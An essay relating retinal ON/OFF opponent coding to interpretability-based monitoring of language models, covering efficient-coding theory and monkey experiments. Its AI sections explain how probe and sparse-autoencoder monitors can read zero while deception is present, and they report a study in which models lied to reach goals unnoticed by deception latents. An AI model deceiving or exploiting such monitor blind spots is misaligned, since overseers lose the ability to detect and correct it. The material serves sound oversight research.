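# Opponent coding in vision and monitoring AI systems for the absence of a safety concept

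## One-sided channels and the several meanings of a zero reading

In opponent coding, which is common in nervous systems, two groups of cells signal opposite changes in one quantity. Cells in the ON channel respond when the quantity rises, and cells in the OFF channel respond when it falls. The best-known case is in the eye, where the quantity is the brightness of light.

A similar issue with positive and negative signs arises in research on artificial intelligence. To find out whether a language model is deceiving a user or helping one commit a crime, researchers can read the numbers the model computes internally as well as the text it produces. Many of their tools register only positive amounts of a concept. When such a tool reads zero, the concept may be absent, but several other explanations are possible, and anyone who wants to treat the zero as reassuring needs to know which one is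 correct.

### How the eye splits a signal

A signed quantity can lie above or below a reference level. Local contrast is an example, since a patch of a scene can be brighter or darker than its background, which counts as zero. Ichinose and Habib (2022) explain in *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* that the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, measures brightness in this relative way.

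A nerve cell that signals by firing more or less often cannot fire fewer than zero times a second, so a cell that is nearly quiet at rest cannot signal a decrease. According to *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, one type of ON cell in the primate retina fires less than once every two seconds in darkness, while its OFF counterpart fires about 20 times a second, so its rate can rise or fall. Losing one side of a signal is called rectification, in which values on one side of a threshold pass through and the rest become zero. An opponent pair compensates by giving positive and negative values their own one-sided channels.

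In mammals, the split happens at the first synapse, or contact between nerve cells, in the visual system. Photoreceptors detect light and signal to bipolar cells, which signal to ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain. In the dark, photoreceptors have a raised voltage and steadily release the chemical messenger glutamate. More light lowers the voltage and reduces the release of glutamate. A bipolar cell's response to this drop depends on its receptors.

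OFF bipolar cells have receptors that excite the cell when glutamate arrives. Their voltage rises in the dark and falls in the light, as the photoreceptor's does, so this connection preserves the sign. ON bipolar cells have a different receptor, mGluR6. When glutamate binds to it, reactions inside the cell close TRPM1, a channel that lets in positive charge, and the voltage stays low. When light reduces the supply of glutamate, TRPM1 opens and the voltage rises, so this connection inverts the sign. Soto, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular mechanism establishing the OFF pathway in vision*, describe how ON cells reach into pockets about 300 nanometres deep in the terminal of a cone, the photoreceptor of daylight vision, while OFF cells touch the base of the same terminal between the pockets.

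Inverting a signal's sign does not by itself lose information, since an ON bipolar cell could raise its voltage for brighter light and lower it for darker light. Schreyer and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear spatial integration in retinal bipolar cells*, recorded voltages from salamander bipolar cells while showing the retina bright and dark spots on a grey background. In one example cell, the voltage rose and fell by similar amounts. In another, it rose for the cell's preferred contrast but did not fall for the opposite one. This one-sidedness, called rectification, varied widely across the 36 cells in the comparison and was strong in many of them.

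More of the negative signal can be lost at the bipolar cell's output. *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, a study of mice, suggests that resting activity differs between these synapses. A synapse that releases plenty of transmitter at rest can signal by releasing either more or less, while one that releases very little can only signal by releasing more. So rectification varies in degree in living tissue, whereas it is exact in the software described below.

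The ON/OFF split does not depend on this particular synapse either. In fruit flies, the cells directly after the photoreceptors respond to light turning on and off, and the ON channel's sign is inverted one layer later. Molina-Obando, Vargas-Fique and colleagues (2019), in *ON selectivity in the Drosophila visual system is a multisynaptic process*, traced this inversion to two kinds of inhibitory ion channel spread over several synapses. They also note ON/OFF splits in smell, hearing, temperature sensing and electrolocation. Gjorgjieva, Meister and Sompolinsky (2019), in *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles*, approach this recurrence as a problem of signalling well with limited energy.

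Rezeanu, Neitz and Neitz (2022) explain in *How We See Black and White* that colour vision has its own opponency, red against green and blue against yellow, in which some wavelengths excite a cell and others inhibit it. ON and OFF refer only to whether the stimulus increases or decreases, and one cell can take part in both schemes.

### The arithmetic of a one-sided reading

Computer scientists usually write rectification as the function ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"):

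ReLU(u) = max(0, u)

The inner value u is the quantity before rectification. For example, u could be −2 for a patch darker than its background, 0 for a patch that matches it and +2 for a brighter patch. A one-sided channel computes max(0, u). An ON/OFF pair computes max(0, u) in one channel and max(0, −u) in the other.

| Inner value u | One-sided channel | ON/OFF pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | (0, 2) |
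| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| +2 | 2 | (2, 0) |

Someone who sees only the one-sided reading cannot tell −2 or −200 from 0. With both readings, ON minus OFF gives u, and ON plus OFF gives its absolute value. A single channel could also preserve the sign and size of u if its resting level were high enough. With 5 added to every inner value, the three readings would be 3, 5 and 7, and rectification would remove nothing.

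### Reading a language model

A language model works through text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the activations. A list of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and much research starts from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in that space, lines along which a concept's strength can be measured. In symbols, the activations x are roughly a weighted sum:

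x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + residual

Each h is a direction, each α is the strength of one concept, and the residual is whatever the listed concepts leave unexplained. Any given token involves only a few concepts, so most of its strengths are zero. A strength can also be negative in this model. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls for a monarch, where the sign of the strength along a gender direction determines whether "king" or "queen" is the fitting word.

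A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without being told in advance what to look for. Researchers train it to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent, with a direction of its own and a strength on each token. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the standard form, in which an encoder computes the strengths z and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

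z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + W_dec z

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and they often far outnumber the activations. σ is ReLU or something close to it, so strengths are never negative. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total strength of the latents. The penalty keeps most latents at zero most of the time. Training does not name the latents, so a person, or more often another language model, looks at the texts on which a latent is strongest and writes a label such as "deception".

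The common designs use different rules for setting latents to zero. Basic ReLU sets negative inner values to zero. JumpReLU keeps an inner value if it reaches a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. TopK keeps the k largest inner values and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 2 and inner values of 5, 4 and 3, the third latent reads zero even though its inner value is 3.

Zhu and colleagues object that, in all three designs, a concept with two poles must take up two latents that point in nearly opposite directions (antipodal latents), or the dictionary loses one pole. They propose a signed dictionary, whose latents may take negative values.

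A probe is simpler and starts from labels. Researchers collect texts that do and do not involve some concept, run the model on them, and train a small classifier on the activations. *Undercurrent* (2026) lists some things earlier probes have detected: whether a model "believes" a statement, how honest or power-seeking it is being, and whether it contains a hidden backdoor. A probe or a set of latents becomes a monitor when somebody adds a rule for raising an alarm.

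*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes of this kind that informed the ones Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies the activations at each token by fixed weights, adds up the products and averages the sums over the text. It then adds a bias b and applies a squashing function to get a number between 0 and 1. The monitor responds if that number exceeds a threshold τ.

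A linear probe's score can be positive or negative, whereas SAE activations are rectified so that they can't fall below zero. The sigmoid maps shifted scores of −2, 0 and +2 to about 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, so all three remain distinct. The alarm rule makes the output one-sided again, because with a threshold τ of 0.6 only the +2 score triggers an alarm, and −2 and 0 produce the same result.

A probe's negative scores are also easy to overinterpret. Kramár and colleagues train their probe to score attacks above zero and benign prompts below it, so a strongly negative score means that a prompt resembles the benign training examples, not that it contains some opposite of a cyberattack.

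### Why a latent can be silent

A latent or a cell is silent when its output is zero, whatever the reason. For a latent with the label "deception", there are at least five:

- The concept is absent. The model is converting a bread recipe to metric units, and deception doesn't come into it.
- Other parts of the network are suppressing the feature, which would otherwise be active. If something in the context pushes the inner value up by 3 and something else pushes it down by 5, the result is −2 and the reading is zero.
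- The opposite is present. The model is volunteering an embarrassing mistake, and it happens to represent candour and deception as two ends of one line.
- The concept is present but below threshold. An inner value of 0.5 disappears under a JumpReLU threshold of 1, and a TopK rule can silence a much larger value if enough other latents exceed it.
- The dictionary or its label misses the concept. The model's representation of deception may sit in the residual, or in latents with other names, while the latent called "deception" responds to something else, such as stories about liars.

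There is evidence for the last of these. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) put language models in a situation where lying helped them reach a goal, and the models lied. While they did, latents automatically labelled as being about deception rarely became active. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, but they are enough to show that a label is a guess about a latent and needs testing on the behaviour that matters.

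Suppression is harder to detect from the output. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that in image classifiers, a unit that has been inhibited and a unit that nothing has activated both read zero after a ReLU. Measuring before the ReLU helps only partly. In the worked example, an inner value of −2 appeared as (0, 2) in an ON/OFF pair, which distinguishes it from 0. But the pair reads the same whether the feature is at −2 because it was suppressed or because its opposite is present, and a feature suppressed from 3 to exactly 0 looks like one that was never active.

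The comparison with the eye is also weak on where zero lies. In vision, zero contrast means that a spot is as bright as its background, which is a fact about the scene. For an SAE latent, zero depends on the encoder's bias, which training sets to balance reconstruction error against sparsity. If the bias is −1, a text with no bearing on the concept can have an inner value of −1. A negative inner value is therefore informative only to someone who knows what value the latent takes on irrelevant text.

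A unit can also be more active because a concept that would lower its activity is missing, which Hesse and colleagues call encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept to that input would reduce the unit's activation. Such a unit needs only a negative connection from a detector of the concept and a source of positive input to keep it active the rest of the time. An image classifier can use this arrangement to tell similar breeds of dog apart, so that the absence of a spaniel's features is part of the evidence for an Irish setter. The same connection that suppresses the unit when the spaniel's features are present leaves it more active when they are missing.

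### Two jobs for a monitor

People want monitors to certify that a dangerous concept, such as deception, is absent, which means treating a low score as clearance. Deployed systems already use low scores this way for misuse. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade in which a probe clears prompts that score at or below a lower threshold, flags those at or above an upper one, and passes only the prompts in between to a slower and more expensive language model. In one configuration, the language model judged 8% of prompts and the probe alone decided the other 92%.

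How strongly a clearance indicates safety depends on how often the monitor misses harm and how common harm is. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores every token of a conversation. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of benign conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data and missed the other 6.9%.

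Suppose those rates held in use, with 5% false alarms on harmless passages. If one passage in a hundred is harmful, then about one silent passage in 1,360 is harmful, roughly a fourteenth of the original rate. If half the passages are harmful, as might happen during an attack, the same probe would leave about one silent passage in 15 harmful. This suggests that silence from a good monitor is evidence of absence whose strength can be calculated, but only for the kinds of harm on which somebody has measured the misses.

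The other job is to notice that a protective concept is missing. The main example is recognition of harm. A model that is about to answer a dangerous request should represent, somewhere, that the request is dangerous. A zero on a harm latent can therefore be a warning, but it is usually normal, because sparse latents are at zero on nearly all text and a harm latent should be inactive on, say, a bread recipe. An alarm for every zero would go off almost constantly. The monitor needs an independent reason to expect the concept, such as a separate detector's judgment that the request is dangerous, and can then raise an alarm when the expected recognition fails to appear. Similarly, Hesse and colleagues point out that a clinician may pay close attention to the absence of a particular symptom. Such an absence is informative because the suspected illness would normally produce the symptom.

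Suppression and dictionary misses affect monitoring for deception differently from monitoring for a missing recognition of harm. If the deception latent reads zero because of suppression or a bad label, the monitor fails to flag a model that is lying. If the harm-recognition latent reads zero because of a bad label, the model may still have recognised the harm, which would make the alarm false. If it reads zero because of suppression, the operators would probably want the alarm, since something in the network has suppressed a recognition that was forming.

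Both jobs require distinguishing the absence of a concept from its opposite. In contrast, the opposite of brighter than the background is darker, and an even grey is neither. The opposite of deception is much less clear. A bread recipe is neither deceptive nor a confession, and an honest mistake is false without being a lie. Similarly, a model that has judged a request harmless is in a different state from one that never considered whether it was harmful. If the network represents "harmful" and "harmless" as two ends of one direction, the first model has a negative value along that direction and the second has a value near zero. A one-sided latent for harm reads zero for both, although only the second model is missing the protective concept.

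## Theory: what a nervous system gains by splitting a signal

The usual explanation for ON and OFF channels is efficiency. Nerve cells signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that use energy, and a cell's response to the same stimulus varies. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, which Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow developed in the 1950s and early 1960s, sensory systems evolved to convey as much information about the world as these limits allow.

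*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) lists the four choices a theorist has to make to turn the hypothesis into a calculation: the quantity to maximise, the constraints (such as a penalty for every spike), the statistics of the natural input, and the kind of function that turns input into response. Most disagreements about the value of ON and OFF channels come from differences in these choices.

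The quantity to maximise is usually the mutual information between a stimulus s and a response r:

I(s; r) = H(r) − H(r | s)

H is entropy, which measures variety in bits. The first term is the variety of responses across all stimuli, and the second is noise, the variety that remains when the stimulus stays the same. A noiseless code that sorts stimuli into two equally common groups carries 1 bit, and one that sorts them into three equally common groups carries log₂3, or about 1.58 bits.

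### The energy argument

*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) cites Lennie's 2003 estimate that the energy spikes require limits sustained activity to well under 1% of cortical neurons at any moment. Under that limit, it matters how many spikes a code uses when nothing is happening.

Suppose a signal is −1 for 10% of the time, 0 for 80% and +1 for 10%. One neuron could carry it by firing at 50 spikes per second for 0, stopping for −1 and rising to 100 for +1. An ON/OFF pair could stay silent for 0, with the ON neuron firing at 50 spikes per second for +1 and the OFF neuron firing at the same rate for −1.

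| Signal | Share of time | Resting neuron (spikes/s) | ON cell (spikes/s) | OFF cell (spikes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 80% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | | 50 | 5 | 5 |

The resting neuron averages 50 spikes per second, and the pair averages 10 in total. The resting neuron fires 40 of its 50 spikes while the signal is zero.

The pair saves more spikes when the signal is zero more often. Suppose positive and negative signals each occur with probability p, and each changes a neuron's firing rate by Δ spikes per second. The resting neuron then averages Δ spikes per second regardless of p, while the pair averages 2pΔ. At p = 1%, the resting neuron fires 50 times as many spikes as the pair. At p = 50%, the signal is never zero and the pair saves nothing.

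### The noise argument

Theorists often model spike counts with the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Over a tenth of a second, the resting neuron in the example fires 5 spikes on average at zero signal, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. At +1 it averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the two sets of counts overlap. A silent pair has a mean of zero, so its variance is also zero.

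The overlap makes the signal much harder to read. Suppose an observer counts spikes for a tenth of a second and guesses the most likely signal. Zero is eight times as common as +1, so with the resting neuron the observer should guess +1 only after 11 or more spikes. That rule misses 58% of the positive signals, and the observer is wrong about 7.5% of the time overall. With the pair, the observer errs only when the cell that should be firing produces no spikes. This occurs for 0.7% of nonzero signals, or about 0.13% of the time overall.

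Silence from both cells is still slightly ambiguous. About one joint silence in 600 occurs despite a real change, and this would rise to about one in 50 if the cells fired at half the rate. So even in this idealised code, how reliably silence indicates no change depends on how strongly the cells respond to a change.

The argument depends heavily on the Poisson assumption, under which a cell with a mean rate of zero never fires. A cell with spontaneous activity or noisy input can fire even when there is no signal.

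### An ON/OFF pair against two ON cells

Both examples compare two cells with one, which favours the pair. A second cell takes resources to build and maintain, and a nervous system could use it in other ways. *Benefits of pathway splitting in sensory coding* (Gjorgjieva, Sompolinsky and Meister, 2014) makes the fairer comparison between an ON/OFF pair and two ON cells with adjustable thresholds.

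Their basic model cell has only two firing rates, zero and a maximum. An ON cell fires at its maximum when the stimulus is above its threshold, and an OFF cell does so when the stimulus is below its own. Spike counts over short windows, typically 10 to 50 milliseconds, follow a Poisson distribution. For each design, they calculated the thresholds that convey the most information.

When Gjorgjieva and colleagues limited only the maximum rate of each cell, an ON/OFF pair and a pair of ON cells conveyed exactly the same information. They could derive this equality but had no intuitive explanation for it at the time. The reason is easiest to see when cells fire so many spikes that noise hardly matters, because two thresholds then divide the stimuli into three equally common groups, giving 1.58 bits in either design. When spikes are few, the ON/OFF pair covers both ends of the range with one cell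 each, while the two ON cells cover the same end more reliably. The gain in reliability exactly offsets the loss of coverage.

With stimuli split into three equal groups, two ON cells need 50% more spikes than an ON-OFF pair to convey the same information. In the ON-OFF pair, the ON cell fires for the top third of stimuli and the OFF cell for the bottom third, so together they average two-thirds of one cell's maximum spike count. In the ON-ON pair, one cell fires for the top third and the other for the top two-thirds, so together they average one full maximum.

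When the limit is on the average rate instead, the ON/OFF pair conveys up to 15% more information rather than saving spikes. This advantage is largest at a total of about 0.4 spikes per window. It shrinks towards zero at very low and very high spike counts, because each ON cell can now have its own maximum rate as well as its own threshold.

Some evidence suggests that a limit on the average firing rate is more realistic than a limit on the maximum. Gjorgjieva and colleagues repeated the calculation with smooth response curves and noise measured in real ganglion cells. With only the maximum rate limited, the model salamander cells fired 12 to 32 times a second on average, whereas real ones fire about 1.1 times. With the average set to its measured value, the best threshold for the salamander cells was 2.0 standard deviations of the stimulus, which matches experiment. The ON/OFF pair then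 carried 1.3 times as much information as two ON cells for the salamander and 1.4 times as much for the macaque.

The advantage also grows if both cells share noise in their input. It peaks when the noise is about as strong as the stimulus, where an ON-OFF pair can carry up to 34% more information than two ON cells, or the same information with as few as 1/3.4 of the spikes. The advantage is larger still if the downstream decoder can only add up weighted spike counts. To give such a decoder the best possible signal-to-noise ratio, two ON cells need four times as many spikes as an ON-OFF pair when the stimuli follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and ten times as many when the distribution has more extreme values.

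By far the largest gains come from rare, large events of either sign. Here the stimulus takes the same three values as in the energy example, but −1 and +1 can be much rarer. Two ON cells can signal −1 only if one of them stops firing, so that cell must fire throughout the common zeros. If the limit on average firing rate is too low for that, the best two-ON design does not signal −1 events and conveys half the available information. When each sign occurs 1% of the time, the ON/OFF pair conveys twice as much as two ON cells over roughly a hundredfold range of average firing rates. To convey more than half the available information, two ON cells can need on the order of a hundred times as many spikes.

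Even so, the result depends on which response curves the theorist allows. A hypothetical cell that fires at both extremes of the stimulus range but not in the middle, paired with an ordinary ON cell, can divide the stimuli into four groups. Under a limit on maximum firing rates, this pair can convey up to 26% more information than the ON/OFF pair. But it uses more spikes, and the ON/OFF pair still conveys the most information per spike.

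### Up to a doubling when energy is scarce

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints*, found that the advantage can be larger. It grows from nothing when energy is plentiful to double the efficiency when energy is very scarce. They limited both the maximum rate and the average energy use, and let responses change smoothly instead of jumping between two rates.

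*Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* summarises the result for a single cell. Without an energy limit, the best code uses all response levels equally often, and an energy limit shifts responses towards low rates. For two cells, the energy saved by splitting the signal is easiest to see with evenly spread stimuli and noise of constant size. If energy is unlimited, the response of each of two ON cells rises steadily from zero to its maximum across the whole range, so it averages half its maximum. In an ON/OFF pair, each cell's response rises over one half of the range and is zero over the other, so it averages a quarter of its maximum. Wang and colleagues found that the best pair of ON cells uses twice as much energy as the best ON/OFF pair at every level of information.

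The doubling of energy differs from the 15% figure partly because the two numbers measure different things. The doubling compares energy use at equal information, and the comparable figure from the 2014 model is up to 50% more spikes. The 15% figure compares information at equal energy use. The theories' predictions also differ when energy is extremely scarce, where the advantage of splitting is largest in Wang and colleagues' model but disappears in the basic 2014 model.

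This disagreement comes mainly from how each group treats noise. Wang and colleagues assumed long counting windows, in which random variations mostly average out, so they could approximate mutual information using Fisher information, which measures how sharply the response changes with the stimulus relative to the noise. They acknowledge that this approximation can fail for short windows. Gjorgjieva and colleagues calculated mutual information directly for short windows with few spikes, where a cell can easily fail to fire.

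Retinal ganglion cells fire about one or a few spikes per window, so the direct calculation probably describes them better than the long-window approximation does. An advantage of 15% to 40% is therefore more plausible than a doubling, at least for signals that vary continuously. The doubling for rare events is a separate result that doesn't depend on the approximation.

### Larger populations

A real sensory system may use many cells for the same quantity, so it has to divide them between ON and OFF. Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2019) extended the two-rate model to any number of cells. They proved that every mixture of ON and OFF cells, including one with only ON cells, conveys the same amount of information when maximum firing rates are limited and thresholds are optimal. They call this result the Equal Coding Theorem.

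The proof also provides an intuition for the result, which was missing in 2014. An observer could look at some of the ON cells first. If one of them has fired, the stimulus must be above that cell's threshold, and the remaining cells add no information. If none has fired, the remaining cells have to divide up the stimuli that are still possible, which they can do equally well as ON or OFF cells if their thresholds are adjusted. For three cells that each fire one spike on average when active, each of the four mixtures of ON and OFF cells conveys 1.04 bits.

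The proof assumes that every ON threshold lies above every OFF threshold, so that no stimulus makes both kinds of cell fire. Simulations of up to ten cells support this assumption, but Gjorgjieva and colleagues have not proved that this arrangement is always best. *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli* (2022) extends the equality to any kind of spike noise and to any response curve that only rises or only falls.

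As before, the mixtures differ in cost. If α is the fraction of OFF cells and R is a cell's average spike count when active, the average count per cell in a large population with little noise is

r(α) = R(α² + (1 − α)²) / 2

With only ON cells, α = 0 and the average is R/2. An equal split gives R/4, the lowest possible value. The difference between mixtures shrinks as noise increases and nearly disappears at very high noise.

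This also explains why an all-ON population needed 50% more firing in the two-cell model and 100% more with Wang and colleagues' smooth curves. With little noise, N thresholds divide the stimuli into N + 1 equal groups, and for an even number of cells an all-ON population fires on average 2(N + 1)/(N + 2) times as much as an equal mixture of ON and OFF cells. That ratio is 1.5 for two cells, 1.83 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. Two cells with only two firing rates each divide the stimuli too coarsely to get the full saving, while a cell whose rate varies smoothly behaves more like a large population of two-rate cells.

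The choice of mixture matters more if downstream cells have to recover the stimulus by adding up weighted spike counts. All mixtures allow equally accurate estimates without noise, but with realistic noise an all-ON population does much worse than a mixed one, because no cell responds to a large range of stimuli. The best mixture contains more OFF cells if negative stimulus values are more spread out than positive ones, as they are for contrast in natural images.

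Real systems often have unequal numbers of ON and OFF cells. OFF cells dominate in insect vision, for instance, and ON cells in the mammalian sense of touch. Gjorgjieva and colleagues conclude that information per spike may not have driven the evolution of these systems, since maximising it would produce equal numbers of ON and OFF cells. Measurements also show asymmetries between the two channels other than cell number.

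### Where the noise enters

The models so far mostly place noise in the spike counts. In *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise*, Brinkman, Weber and colleagues (2016) point out that spike generation is nearly deterministic in experiments, so most of the variability probably comes from earlier stages. They modelled a circuit with noise before, at and after the step that turns input into response, and looked for the response curve that would let a simple weighted readout estimate the stimulus with the least error.

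The best response curve depended strongly on where noise entered, even when the overall amount of noise was the same. Noise before the step can't be separated from the stimulus, so the best curve is shallow and covers the wider range of inputs. Poisson-like noise at the step grows with the response, so the best curve gives the most common stimuli weak or zero responses. Noise after the step has a fixed size, so a steeper curve makes the signal stand out from it.

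In a circuit with two channels, noise after the step can reverse the advantage of ON/OFF coding. A reader recovers the stimulus from an ON/OFF pair by subtracting one output from the other, and from two ON cells by adding them. Suppose each output picks up noise with variance σ², and the two noises have correlation ρ. With equal weights, the noise variance in each readout is:

ON minus OFF: 2σ²(1 − ρ)

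ON plus ON: 2σ²(1 + ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, so that the outputs tend to err in the same direction, subtraction leaves a variance of σ² and addition leaves 3σ². If ρ is −0.5, the two variances swap. Brinkman and colleagues found that two ON cells can be the better design when this later noise is negatively correlated. The 2014 model had no noise at this point, so it could not show the effect.

Their results may also explain why the amount of rectification in the retina changes with the light. The synapse between cone bipolar cells and ganglion cells rectifies strongly in daylight and is almost linear in dimmer conditions. In starlight, most of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons. This noise enters before the rectifying step, which favours a shallow curve. In brighter light, noise from the retina's own circuits matters more, which favours a more nonlinear response. On this account,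 a retina that always rectified to the same degree would do worse.

### Noise and the layout of receptive fields

A ganglion cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. The receptive fields of each cell type form a mosaic that covers the whole visual field. The mosaics of ON and OFF cells can line up, so that each ON cell shares its patch with an OFF cell, or they can be offset. *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics* (Jun, Field and Pearson, 2021) compares how much information the two arrangements convey.

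A model retina of 100 units was trained on small patches of natural scenes to maximise information while holding each unit's average firing rate fixed. The units separated into ON and OFF types, with strongly rectified responses, although nothing in the setup assigned them to either type. Each type formed a roughly hexagonal mosaic. The two mosaics lined up when output noise was low and were offset when it was high, with an abrupt change between the two arrangements.

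Output noise affects whether the ON and OFF mosaics are aligned or offset by changing the best firing threshold. With more noise, a unit works better if it fires mainly for strong stimuli, which requires a higher threshold. Neighbouring ON and OFF units with high thresholds are rarely active together, so they can cover slightly different places without repeating each other's information. At low thresholds, only ON and OFF units with the same centre avoid most of this repetition. Scenes with more extreme brightness or contrast also raise the best threshold. When Jun and colleagues added more such images to the training set, the mosaics became offset at lower noise.

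Earlier recordings by the same group had found that the mosaics of ON and OFF cells that encode similar features are offset in real retinas. Jun and colleagues take this as a sign that the retina is tuned for poor viewing conditions, such as dim or low-contrast scenes, where wasting signal matters most. Offsetting the mosaics adds only about 4% to the information, compared with about 20% for the surround, the outer ring of a receptive field that opposes its centre.

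### Testing the economic explanation

These results all describe the best design under constraints that the theorist chose. They show that splitting a signal would be economical, but not that it evolved for that reason. The theory also explains only part of the retina. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) credits efficient coding with explaining the ON/OFF split, but notes that reducing redundancy would require only two types of ganglion cell, one ON and one OFF, whereas the retina has dozens. The paper suggests treating the retina as a device that selects useful information and discards the rest.

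Recordings from living animals challenge the idea of economical firing more directly, since most evidence for it comes from retinas removed from the eye. In *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues (2023) recorded from the fibres that carry the retina's output in mice with their heads held still. The median resting rate was 20 spikes per second in awake mice and 2 under anaesthesia. The awake retina conveyed a similar amount of information per second to the anaesthetised one, so it conveyed less per spike, although a simple linear readout worked better on its output.

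Of 84 ON cells in the awake mice, 36 hardly responded to increases in light and signalled decreases by lowering their firing rate from an average of about 62 spikes per second. These cells work much like the resting neuron in the energy example, which uses more energy than the ON/OFF pair that is supposed to replace it. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* describes the retina's energy efficiency in living animals as debated.

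These recordings weaken the premise that evolution was minimising the number of spikes, but they don't refute the mathematics. A retina that fires a lot may still fire less than it would without OFF cells, and the advantage for a linear readout doesn't depend on sparse firing. There are also other possible explanations for the split. Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2014) mention that a moving object produces a brightness change of one sign at its front edge and the opposite sign at its back edge. With ON and OFF channels, the brain can process both edges with the same kind of motion circuit.

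Efficiency does not explain why a nervous system would detect absence. A dark spot is a change in the stimulus, just as a bright spot is, and both cells in an efficient ON/OFF pair are silent when the stimulus is near the reference level.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to add a second channel for a quantity that can only be absent or present. Suppose the quantity is present 10% of the time. A cell that fires 50 spikes per second when the quantity is present, and is otherwise silent, averages 5 spikes per second. A second cell that fires at the same rate when the quantity is absent would add an average of 45. If the first cell rarely misses the quantity, its silence already provides the same information.

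In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) reached a related conclusion with a more general theory. They found that whether nervous systems split a variable into ON and OFF channels depends on how sparse the variable is. Splitting is optimal for the dense codes of the retina but not for the sparse codes of the cortex. This is consistent with the finding that rare events favour an ON/OFF pair, because those events were rare departures in both directions from a common middle value. A variable that usually sits at the bottom of its range can depart in only one direction, so a single, mostly silent cell can encode it efficiently.

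A concept such as deception in a language model could be a variable of this second kind, if it is usually absent and has no opposite. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder discourages activity, much as limited energy does in a neuron, and would then favour a single latent that stays at zero when the concept is absent.

A reason to signal absence actively would have to come from the consequences of failing to detect it, which mutual information does not measure. The 2019 paper by Gjorgjieva and colleagues acknowledges that its measures of efficiency ignore differences in how much stimuli matter. Missing a predator's shadow counts as no worse under these measures than missing an equally rare and equally large flicker of light.

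## Animal and human experiments: what is lost when one channel is missing

Calculations of efficiency show what a nervous system could gain from an ON/OFF pair, but not which signals an animal uses when it looks for a light or a shadow. Researchers can test this by blocking one channel. If the ON channel stops working, a brightening spot may still lower the firing of OFF cells, so some of the information may still reach the brain, but the animal may not be able to use it.

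### Blocking the ON channel in monkeys

Experimenters usually block the ON channel with 2-amino-4-phosphonobutyrate (APB), a synthetic relative of glutamate. APB acts on the mGluR6 receptors of ON bipolar cells as glutamate does, and so keeps the cells in their dark state however bright the light becomes. OFF bipolar cells have different receptors, so they keep working.

Slaughter and Miller discovered this effect in eyes taken from mudpuppies (a kind of salamander) and rabbits. Schiller (1982), in *Central connections of the retinal ON and OFF pathways*, tested it in rhesus monkeys by infusing APB into the eye and recording from the brain. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex, ON cells stopped responding and OFF cells changed little. Cells in the cortex stopped responding to bright edges.

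The recordings also counted against some popular explanations for the split. OFF cells kept their surrounds when APB blocked the ON channel, although one explanation held that the two channels interact to create the antagonism between the centre and surround of a receptive field. Cortical cells kept their preferences for the orientation of an edge and the direction in which it moves, which another explanation attributed to the cortex combining ON and OFF signals. In a 2013 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Schiller gives the example of a cell that responded about four times as strongly to downward movement as to upward movement, and still preferred downward movement without ON input.

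The ON channel may still play a part in orientation tuning in an intact brain. Ichinose and Habib describe more recent evidence from tree shrews and cats that the layout of ON and OFF regions within a cortical cell's receptive field predicts the orientation it prefers. *The ON-OFF dichotomy in visual processing* (Westheimer, 2007) offers a way to reconcile the findings by suggesting that a cortical cell can give its characteristic response as long as it gets some input from either channel. Both channels may then contribute to the tuning, even though the cell can stay tuned without one of them.

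Schiller, Sandell and Maunsell followed recordings with tests of behaviour in *Functions of the ON and OFF channels of the visual system* (1986). Schiller's lecture gives figures for a detection experiment of this kind. A monkey fixed its gaze on a point, and then a spot brighter or darker than the background appeared at one of several places. The monkey earned a drop of apple juice by looking at the spot.

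| Spot | Drug | Correct responses | Average time to eye movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter than background | None | Over 90% | 253 ms |
| Brighter than background | APB | Slightly above chance | 406 ms |
| Darker than background | None | About 95% | About 250 ms |
| Darker than background | APB | About 95% | About 250 ms |

The monkey became much worse at detecting bright spots but detected dark spots almost as well as before. Its OFF cells were therefore still working, but any drop in their firing when a bright spot appeared was not enough for normal detection.

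Theory could not have established this result, because mutual information gives a fall in firing the same weight as a rise. It measures what an ideal observer could learn. A real brain may respond to rises and largely ignore falls, and only a behavioural experiment can show whether it does.

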